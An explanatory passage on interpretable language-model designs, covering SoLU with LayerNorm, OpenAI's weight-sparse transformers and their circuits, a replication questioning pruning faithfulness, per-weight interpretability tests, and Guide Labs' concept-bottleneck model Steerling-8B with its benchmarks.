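SoLU on its own made models perform only as well as standard models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greatest in the largest models. Elhage and colleagues thought companies would be unlikely to accept this, because training an equally good model would require millions of dollars more.

The researchers fixed this by adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's numbers to a standard size. Each SoLU model then performed like a standard model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and training slowed by less than 1 per cent. Scores on other language tests were similar overall, though SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia.

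Unfortunately, LayerNorm may also have let superposition back in. If every important feature in a layer is spread over many neurons, SoLU makes the whole list small, and LayerNorm makes it large again. It also cancels the denominator in SoLU's formula:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

Dividing by the total therefore changes the numbers that researchers inspect without changing what reaches the next layer. The factor $e^x$ still amplifies large values more than small ones, so some features may end up on single neurons while others remain spread across several neurons and pass through as small activations.

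To look for these hidden features, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, because he knew whether each example came from before or after LayerNorm, but the difference was large. Elhage and colleagues suspect the hidden features are essential to the model's performance and harder to study than features in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU neurons could wrongly conclude they had found all the model's features.

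In a note added after publication, the researchers also say they are less confident in their readability test, because it used only passages that activated a neuron strongly. They no longer think such passages are a good guide to how the neuron behaves the rest of the time. The figures of 35 and 60 per cent therefore describe how easily people can label a neuron's strongest activations, not how much of the network they understand. Anthropic's researchers later put more effort into separating features after training.

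### Other designs for language models

The survey by Gao and colleagues sorts interpretable designs for language models into five groups. A designer can build the model from functions that people can plot, tie its internal variables to named concepts, separate its representations into independent parts, divide the work among modules, or encourage most of the network to stay inactive.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks belong to the first group. They learn a curve for every connection, like the curves in an additive model, but stack them in layers. According to the survey, they often become slow and unstable to train as they grow, and perform worse than standard networks. Backpack models store several fixed meanings for each word and predict the next token from a weighted sum of them, although the weights depend on the whole context. With codebook features, each layer must represent its activity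 using a few entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers have tested them only on relatively small language models and a limited set of tasks, whereas SoLU has been tested on a much larger model, with 50 billion parameters.

Expert-based models send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, so a person can at least see which ones the model used. One recent variant makes each expert a single linear neuron. It improved predictions at several compute budgets, but the evidence that people can interpret it comes from a small case study.

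### Setting almost every weight to zero

OpenAI's experiment limits how many connections each neuron has. In a standard transformer, each neuron connects to every channel, or position, in the residual stream, the list of numbers that the layers share. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao (not the author of the survey), Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly all these connections have a weight of zero. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

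Training starts with an ordinary dense network. After each update, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps progressively fewer over roughly the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activation values at many points in the network.

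These models are far from general-purpose. Most have eight layers and read up to 256 tokens at a time, and they learned only from Python code generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The researchers also gave them a dense table of how often one token follows another, so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to store these frequencies.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the correct continuation is "in" or a colon, depending on whether a loop began with "for" or "while". In another, it depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

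For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as individual neurons and attention channels, and edges, the non-zero weights between them. A pruning program learned which nodes to keep by minimising a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes. It replaced each discarded node's activity with that node's average over the training text, a method called mean ablation. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent every time.

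At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar training loss. When the researchers ablated only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

They also measured the trade-off between readability and performance, which DARPA's chart had shown without measurements. Keeping fewer non-zero weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the network wider, with the same number of non-zero weights, improved both, so in principle a developer can make a model more readable without losing performance by making it larger. However, they had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

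### The circuit that closes quotation marks

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The model's circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses an attention head, which compares a "query" from the latest token with a "key" from each token so far, then copies "values" from the tokens that match best. The circuit works like this:

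1. In the first feedforward block, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query is nearly constant, so the head always looks for the quotation mark and copies its type to the latest token.
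3. A positive result makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative result makes it use a single one.

Suppose there are five tokens to compare, and the head gives the opening mark a matching score of 5 and the others a score of 0. These numbers are invented. The softmax function gives the mark

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 4} \approx 0.97$$

or 97 per cent of the attention. If the mark is double, its value is +1, and the head passes on 0.97. If it is single, the head passes on −0.97. Nothing in between matters much, so the model can close the string correctly without analysing what it contains.

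The researchers used ordinary code to test the claim that the query is constant. Removing the query raised the loss by 0.000147 per token, while fixing it at a constant value raised the loss by only 0.000026. The constant therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the query's effect on the loss.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues hope people will eventually be able to find such a circuit by following the connections, without starting from a particular task. Some of this circuit's nodes, but not all, have the same meaning throughout the training data.

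### The circuit that counts brackets

In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit has a signal that switches on at each opening bracket. One attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

This method is a bit odd because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. The following example uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

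| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |

The researchers used the circuit to predict two kinds of mistake, then tested the predictions. The full, unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and its failures tracked the strength of the averaged signal. A comment containing unmatched brackets also caused the model to make a mistake. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists.

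The explanation predicted errors on new inputs, and the full model made them. This is much better evidence of faithfulness than a small circuit with a low loss. The result also suggests that studying a sparse model can reveal how ordinary models work, though the two kinds of model could make the same mistake for different reasons.

The explanation took considerable work, however. The researchers removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled two signals to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts omitted from the simple description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

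The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. In the third, the model works out a variable's type in two steps. It first copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines the variable, then later uses the name to find that place again. The researchers could only partly explain this circuit.

### The cost, and bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use. This is partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights break up those blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its specialised matrix circuits, compared with about 60 trillion on its other circuits. Training is also inefficient because many neurons end up permanently inactive.

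Better software could make models with scattered weights more efficient, but Gao and colleagues argue that they can never match the efficiency of dense models, even on specially designed chips. They consider it infeasible to build frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, this way. In a forum post also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the OpenAI team sets the smaller goal of building a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Such a model might contain patterns that researchers could look for in larger systems.

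Even this goal depends on explaining much larger circuits. When leogao (2025) posted the work on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that complex behaviour may need circuits so large that only automated tools could handle them, or may have no simple description.

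One way to avoid this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one that already exists. Researchers train the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activity between the two networks before each attention and feedforward block. Training rewards accurate translations and good predictions when a computation starts in one network and finishes in the other. A researcher can then change a readable node in the sparse model and use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one.

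Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model. They first gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to the value for a single mark. When this change was translated to the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second test, they changed a signal for lines of code that should end in a colon, such as those starting with "while". The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker. These are preliminary results for two hand-picked signals in a small model. The researchers suggest that a bridged model could focus on one important behaviour, such as deception, without anyone having to explain the whole system.

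Another option is to make only part of an existing model sparse. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models of up to 7 billion parameters to use fewer attention connections. They report that a model can keep its original loss with only about 0.4 per cent of those connections. These models are much larger than those in OpenAI's experiment and apparently predict as well as before, but the method simplifies only how information moves between tokens, so the feedforward neurons that SoLU was meant to clarify would still be hard to read.

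### Do the circuits show what the model does?

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful. The circuits don't reliably pass either of two tests from a stricter method called causal scrubbing. The first replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activity with values from other texts, instead of one fixed average. The second swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent, to check that the model's behaviour stays the same.

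A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme investigated this problem in a replication posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in February 2026 (narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). The fellow trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and tested them on three language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as OpenAI had found, and these circuits looked interpretable. On a task about question marks, though, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

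The fellow then gave the pruning program a nonsense version of the pronoun task. In the real task, the model should continue a phrase such as "when Leo ran home," with "he". In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A language model wouldn't have learned this rule from stories, but pruning found a circuit that followed it with over 95 per cent accuracy. The circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. Choosing which nodes to delete can therefore produce behaviour that the original model doesn't have.

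This is possible because there are so many combinations of nodes to remove, and the program can search them for deletions whose side effects happen to push the output towards the right answer. LayerNorm can help because the few nodes that contribute to the answer after pruning may produce a weak combined signal, which LayerNorm scales up. When the fellow held the scaling at its original level, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

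Some nodes also changed their roles after pruning. In one circuit, a node separated questions from statements, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focused on a person's name spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes were active almost only on names. So an accurate description of that circuit would leave out how the full model finds the name.

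The clearest mismatch came from sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These methods give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on about 81 per cent of such sentences, so it can't have relied mainly on the second method. The fellow ran the pruning program 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were wrong on almost every same-gender sentence.

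These results don't transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits. The fellow mostly set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their average (mean ablation), because this usually gave smaller circuits. The fellow later acknowledged that mean ablation might have been more faithful, but with it even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The fellow also says that the results show a flaw in the pruning method and provide little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

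OpenAI's bracket circuit correctly predicted the full model's mistakes, so this criticism applies less to it than to the claim that circuits are 16 times smaller, which relies on pruning across all 20 tasks. To test that claim, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a pruning method that penalises unfaithful circuits.

### Reading one weight at a time

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses no pruning. It examines whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) describe the method more fully in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*.

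They set one weight to zero and record which predictions change. A language model reads the affected passages and proposes up to 100 rules, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the researchers switch the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies, then calculate

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{on}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{on}}}$$

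Here $L_{\text{on}}$ is the loss with the weight always on, $L_{\text{off}}$ with it always off, and $L_{\text{rule}}$ with it on only where the rule applies. If these losses are 2.0000, 2.0010 and 2.0001, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the weight's effect.

In a second test, the researchers leave the weight on only where the rule does not apply. A good rule should recover almost none of the effect here. To pass, a rule must recover at least 75 per cent of the effect in the first test and at most 25 per cent in the second. It also can't apply to more than half of all tokens, since a reader would learn very little from a rule that applied almost everywhere.

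Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied this test to OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from the LessWrong replication, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. The table shows the share of non-zero weights with a rule that worked on text the language model hadn't seen.

| Model | One held-out sample | Reliable across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| LessWrong replication, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
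| LessWrong replication, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ranges in the ICML abstract, 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, match the first column. The stricter test lowers all the figures but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. In Pythia-70m, about half the variation in scores came from which text the researchers happened to use, while in the sparse models nearly all of it came from real differences between weights.

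This supports sparse training without relying on the pruning method that the LessWrong replication criticised. In OpenAI's model, for example, one neuron responds to numbers, and its nine non-zero input weights have separate rules for categories such as one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Someone who looked only at the neuron's overall activity would miss these rules.

Even so, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's model had no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The share also depends on which language model writes the rules. Before the stricter test, switching between four language models changed the results by up to about 30 percentage points, though sparse models always did better.

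Some of the unexplained weights may be explainable in other ways. The test uses rules written as short Python functions that look at particular tokens, usually within two or three places of each other. A weight that matters only when a passage refers to a person would probably fail this test, even if its role were easy to describe in English.

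## Steerling-8B, a language model trained with built-in concepts

Researchers who made transformers sparse had to work out afterwards what the simpler parts did, whereas a concept bottleneck uses concepts that are named in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues applied this design to language models. They had ChatGPT write concepts for several datasets of reviews and news articles, and they report that the resulting classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones. They also built a text generator that people could steer through its concepts. But each concept list was short, and the news categories were subjects such as world, sport, business and technology. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for a model that learns from web text, code, mathematics and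 scientific papers.

Guide Labs, the company where Madsen and Ismail's team works, has tried to build a general version. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. In its February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. Guide Labs released the base model's weights and code at the same time, and a full technical report in June.

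### Labelling a trillion tokens

Nobody can label a trillion tokens by hand, so Madsen and colleagues automated the work with a pipeline called Atlas, which has three stages:

1. **Tags.** The researchers split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, described each chunk with free-form tags. For a passage about finding rare Pokémon, the tags included "video-games", "how-to" and "neutral". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
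2. **Concepts.** A program grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. Mistral scored each cluster for coherence, and the researchers discarded about 17,000. A language model then named the rest and merged near-duplicates. With 126 labels for tone, demographic references and alignment, the library has 33,732 entries.
3. **Labels.** The researchers trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts and ran it over about 11 billion chunks.

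The labels are rough. Mistral, acting as judge, rated how well each label fitted its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5. Labels derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50, while the smaller model's labels on new text averaged 2.94. The researchers count a score of 2 as a success, although their instructions to the judge define 2 as a weak or tangential connection. Mistral may be a little harsh, since people's scores on small samples from the first two stages were about 0.4 higher. Still, Steerling learns its concepts from these labels as if they were correct, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found with images that consistent labelling mistakes don't average out in training.

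The researchers also tested whether the concept names mean anything to people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were most over-represented in text with that label. Nine people saw the lists without the names and wrote names of their own. They rated the list a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses and incoherent or noisy in 17 per cent. Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

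| Candidate name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas's name | 3.98 |
| A name written by another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 |

This is decent evidence that Atlas's names suit the text they label, and using other people's names as a comparison was a good idea. But 34 concepts are only about 0.1 per cent of the library, and the researchers acknowledge that the study doesn't certify every concept. The study also tests only the library, not whether Steerling's internal variables match the names.

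### Filling in blanks

Steerling generates text by filling in blanks, using a method called masked diffusion, whereas most language models write from left to right. During training, the program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from what remains. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 blanks. It fills in the one it is most confident about, recalculates its predictions for the others, and repeats until the block is full, then starts the next block.

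Madsen and colleagues chose this method partly because concepts usually span whole phrases. It also teaches the model to handle missing words, so a researcher can blank out part of a prompt and measure the effect without giving the model an input unlike anything in its training.

The concept module sits after the model's 32 transformer layers. For each position, the last layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*, and the module rewrites it as

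$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers the 33,732 known concepts from Atlas. Each $k_i$ is a concept's activation, between 0 and 1, and each $K_i$ is a learned direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the concept. The second sum covers 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts can be active at one position. The last term, ε, is the residual.

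To make the model use these concepts, training adds three losses to the usual one for predicting tokens. The first compares the known concepts with Atlas's labels. Each label applies to a whole chunk, so the program calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once among the hidden tokens. If the concept's activations at three hidden tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.64. The second loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the known ones miss, and the third discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. The program also drops the residual at random, 10 per cent of the time at first and 30 per cent later, to keep the model from depending on it.

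### One word, and what happens when a concept is suppressed

The final step from *h* to the logits is linear, so each token's logit splits into one contribution per concept:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Here $W_y$ holds the weights for token *y* in the model's final table. The product $K_i \cdot W_y$ is the alignment between concept *i* and that token, which is how much the concept raises the token's logit when fully active.

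Suppose the model has to fill the blank in "The judge rejected the ___" and the only candidates are "appeal" and "offer". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Part | Activation | Alignment with "appeal" | Contribution | Alignment with "offer" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court proceedings | 0.9 | 4.0 | +3.6 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Business negotiation | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 5.0 | +1.5 |
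| A discovered concept | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Residual | | | +0.2 | | +0.9 |
| Logit | | | 4.0 | | 2.5 |

The softmax function turns these logits into an 82 per cent chance of "appeal". A reader can see that the court concept is the main reason, much as an applicant can see which entry lowered her credit score.

Suppose a user wants to suppress legal content. Deleting the court row lowers the score for "appeal" to 0.4 and raises the score for "offer" to 3.4, so the chance of "appeal" falls to 5 per cent. "Offer" rises as a side effect, because the deleted concept had been lowering its score. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the same effect would promote many irrelevant words. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the model became more likely to write "problem" and "breakpoints".

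Their solution is to subtract only the positive contributions:

$$\ell_v \rightarrow \ell_v - s \cdot \max(0,\; e_c \cdot W_v)$$

where $e_c$ is the concept's direction scaled to length 1 and *s* is a strength that the user sets. If *s* is just large enough to remove the court concept's 3.6 points from "appeal", then "offer" stays at 2.5 and the chance of "appeal" is 11 per cent.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

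Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces explanations that meet five conditions:

1. **Nativeness.** The variables named in the explanation take part in computing the output.
2. **Agreement.** The explanation predicts how the output will change when someone changes those variables, within a stated tolerance.
3. **Validity.** Training has prepared the model for such changes.
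4. **Interpretation.** Each name accurately describes what its variable encodes.
5. **Coverage.** The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

The researchers describe inherent interpretability as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model. Steerling's concepts come from its last layer, and the 32 layers that produce them are as opaque as any other transformer's.

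If someone asks Steerling for 36 + 59, the explanation might list a concept such as "addition", but that concept would probably contribute about as much to 94 as to 95. Whatever produces the right number must come from discovered concepts, the residual or subtle differences in alignment, none of which would describe the calculation. Atlas's concepts mostly describe what a passage is about, so they suit questions about topic and tone better than questions about reasoning.

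The conditions also let the developer choose the tolerance and the share. A model whose concepts explained a tenth of each prediction could qualify if its developer set the share at a tenth.

Nativeness and exact agreement are also easier to achieve than they sound. The residual is defined as whatever remains after the concepts, so the three parts always add up to the original *h*, even if every $K_i$ is a random direction. Editing a concept changes the output only because the program leaves the residual unchanged. If it recalculated the residual after the edit, the change in the residual would cancel the edit. The arithmetic in the worked example is therefore reliable, but it doesn't show that the concepts matter to the model. That depends on how much they contribute and whether their names are accurate.

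### How much the concepts carry

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues take the absolute sizes of three contributions to a token's logit: the total from known concepts, the total from discovered concepts, and the residual. The concepts' share is the sum of the first two divided by the sum of all three. In the example, it is 95 per cent for "appeal" and 64 per cent for "offer". The share averaged 85.1 per cent after Steerling's main training run, 87.6 per cent after a second stage called mid-training, and 89.3 per cent after training to follow instructions.

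These figures are less impressive than they look because they combine known and discovered concepts. Discovered concepts have no names when training ends, so someone has to work out what they mean, as with a sparse autoencoder's features. The published share doesn't show how much of a prediction depends on the 33,732 concepts that came with names.

The share also depends on how freely the discovered concepts can fit the data. In a smaller test model, Madsen and colleagues compared two versions of the discovered concepts. The version with many more parameters raised the share from about 80 to 90 per cent, but the known concepts were no better aligned with their names.

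Using absolute sizes can also hide the residual's importance. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the discovered concepts subtract 4 and the residual adds 1. The concepts then make up 90 per cent of the total by absolute size, even though the residual contributes half of the final logit of 2.

Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs reports that doing so in the finished model had only a small effect on its scores on several standard benchmarks. This is the best evidence that Steerling's predictions depend mainly on its concepts, though again it doesn't separate the effect of the known concepts from that of the discovered ones.

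When Madsen and colleagues trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters without a residual, its loss was much higher throughout training than with one. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for passages, levelled off at about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the same model with a residual. Guessing would score 25 per cent. A true bottleneck therefore hurt performance even at this size, and Steerling avoids this by keeping the residual as a side channel.

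### Whether the names fit

Each concept's direction raises the logits of some tokens more than others. Madsen and colleagues gave Mistral the tokens whose logits each direction raised most and asked it to rate how well they matched the concept's name on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means a partial match with significant off-topic tokens, and 4 means a good match with minor noise. The average after mid-training was 3.77.

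The researchers also report a concept loss of 0.002, but this is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because the loss is averaged over all 33,732 concepts and almost all of them are absent from any given chunk. Atlas's labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each chunk in its held-out test. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs gives a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2 per cent for detecting known concepts in new text.

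Neither detection nor matching tokens rules out concept leakage, because Steerling's activations, like the scores in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment, are graded rather than yes-or-no. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a leaky concept can meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth.

To limit leakage, the researchers often replaced the model's own concept activations with Atlas's labels during training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score for the match between names and tokens reached about 3.7 when they kept doing this half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased it out. They had to phase it out during Steerling's mid-training because a model in use has no labels to rely on. The match didn't get worse, but the score measures only each concept's direction, so it can't be used to detect information hidden in the activations.

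The loss that keeps known and discovered concepts separate is also incomplete, because it penalises only linear overlap. Even that overlap nearly doubled, from 1.55 to 2.86 on the researchers' scale, when they trained Steerling to follow instructions. They aren't sure why, but suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in a conversation, where the user's text and the assistant's reply can be about different things.

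A more general worry is that a model trained on explanations may learn to look interpretable without being so. The additive structure gives some protection, because the contributions are actual parts of the logit rather than the model's description of itself. The concept names are more vulnerable, because Mistral wrote the tags, judged the clusters, named them, rated the labels, and scored how well the finished model's tokens matched the names. If Mistral makes systematic errors about a subject, the labels and the test may share them. The human study is only a partial check, because it covered the concept library and not the finished model.

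### Steering by concept

Suppressing a concept at the final step is simple subtraction. To steer towards a concept, the program instead adds the concept's direction to the model's activity from a chosen layer onwards, before the concept module. The remaining layers process the change non-linearly, so a table of contributions can't predict the result exactly.

Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts. Mistral rated how strongly each passage expressed the concept and how well it read, both from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

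| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering before mid-training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before mid-training, about a third of the less common concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers steered the model toward them. The model had not been trained with added concepts, so it had not learned to respond to them. This failed the validity condition even though the concepts were part of the architecture.

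The researchers fixed some of this with four short training phases. In each phase, they added concepts to the model's activity and rewarded the model for activating those concepts and for writing words typical of them. In a controlled comparison, the added training improved steering and left benchmark scores nearly unchanged.

Steering now puts more of the concept into the text than a prompt does, but the text reads worse, and the two methods' combined scores are about equal. The prompt was tested only on the earlier version of the model, so it might do better on the current one. A developer may still prefer steering because a user's messages can't override it as they can an instruction.

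Guide Labs also says that concept control could replace thousands of safety training examples. The published benchmark doesn't test this claim, because it measures how well steering adds a concept, while a safety application would mostly need to remove one. Atlas also has only 8 labels in its alignment category.

### Tracing an output to the prompt and the training data

Madsen and colleagues use a method called integrated gradients to find which words in a prompt mattered. It gradually changes each word's numerical representation from the blank to the actual word and adds up the effect on the output. The blank is a better starting point than the arbitrary ones used with ordinary models because it appeared throughout Steerling's training. The researchers say the model was trained on every state along this path, but that seems too strong, because each token in training was either visible or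 hidden, never partway between.

The link to training data is looser. The company stores a numerical summary of each of the 11 billion training chunks and retrieves those most similar to a passage Steerling has written. The search finds a known chunk among its top ten results 96.8 per cent of the time, but a similar chunk may not have influenced the output. Madsen and colleagues claim only similarity, not causation, since estimating a chunk's influence would mean working out how the model would differ without it.

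The researchers argue that retrieval automatically reflects a model's representations if the same network makes both the predictions and the summaries. But a different model made the summaries for Steerling, and a small translation network converts Steerling's activity into that model's format, so the similarity is not based entirely on Steerling's own representations. The retrieved text could give someone useful leads on the source of a claim, but they would have to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

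### Does interpretability cost more as models grow?

The concept module makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling's parameters, a small addition compared with the 100 to 1,000 times more computing power that OpenAI's sparse models needed. The larger concern is that forcing a model to use concepts might make it worse at predicting text, and that this effect might grow with scale.

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models to find out. Two generate text from left to right and two use diffusion, and one of each pair has a concept module. For several computing budgets, they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a curve to the results. The table shows how much the loss falls for each tenfold increase in computing power, calculated from the fitted exponents.

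| Model family | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 15.3% |

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a company summary with the same title as the paper, describes models with built-in concepts as having the same scaling slope as ordinary models, with a small constant gap. The fitted slopes are steeper with concepts, which would suggest that these models eventually overtake ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues give a more likely explanation, which is that the concept library is the same size for every model and so makes up 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest one. This handicaps small models and exaggerates how quickly performance improves with size.

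The study therefore found no sign of a growing penalty, which is encouraging. The researchers say it spans three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the budgets they list differ by a factor of only about 50. Training Steerling took roughly 250 times more computing power than the largest of these budgets. The company didn't train a version without concepts for comparison, so the penalty at 8 billion parameters is unknown.

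The curve predicted Steerling's performance fairly well, implying a loss of 2.61 when the actual loss was 2.72. The researchers present this as evidence that developers can plan interpretable models in advance, and think a frontier-scale version is feasible.

They also report that all four of their interpretability measures improved with more computing power. This held on average across the test models, with a lot of scatter. But during Steerling's main training run, the overlap between known and discovered concepts rose sharply in the final third, and the match between names and tokens peaked in the first third. The researchers blame their training schedule, which hid too many words towards the end.

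### Benchmarks against ordinary models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. Two test mathematics, and the other five cover common sense, science and general knowledge. The last two columns are averages calculated from their scores. Computing power is given relative to Steerling's, based on Guide Labs' estimates.

| Model | Computing power | All seven | Mathematics | Other five |
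|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 26.2 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 8.7 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 11.7 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 50.9 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 43.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 35.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 32.4 | 71.1 |

Steerling beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall because of its mathematics score. On the other five tests, it has the lowest average of the seven models. Much of its mathematics score came from mid-training, a late stage that added more mathematics to the training data. Before mid-training, Steerling got 14 per cent of the questions right on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, about the same as LLaMA2's 13 per cent. Afterwards it got 44 per cent.

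The company says Steerling is within about 10 per cent of the other models on average, which is roughly true, but that average includes the two weak models. OLMo 2 is almost 16 points ahead. LLaDA, which leads by 10 points, may be the most informative comparison because it also uses masked diffusion and had only about twice the computing power.

These gaps don't show how much interpretability alone lowers performance, because the models also differ in data and training. Steerling's main training data contained little mathematics or code, and its training schedule damaged some of its general knowledge, which mid-training later restored. The other models' scores come mostly from their own developers, who may have run the tests differently.

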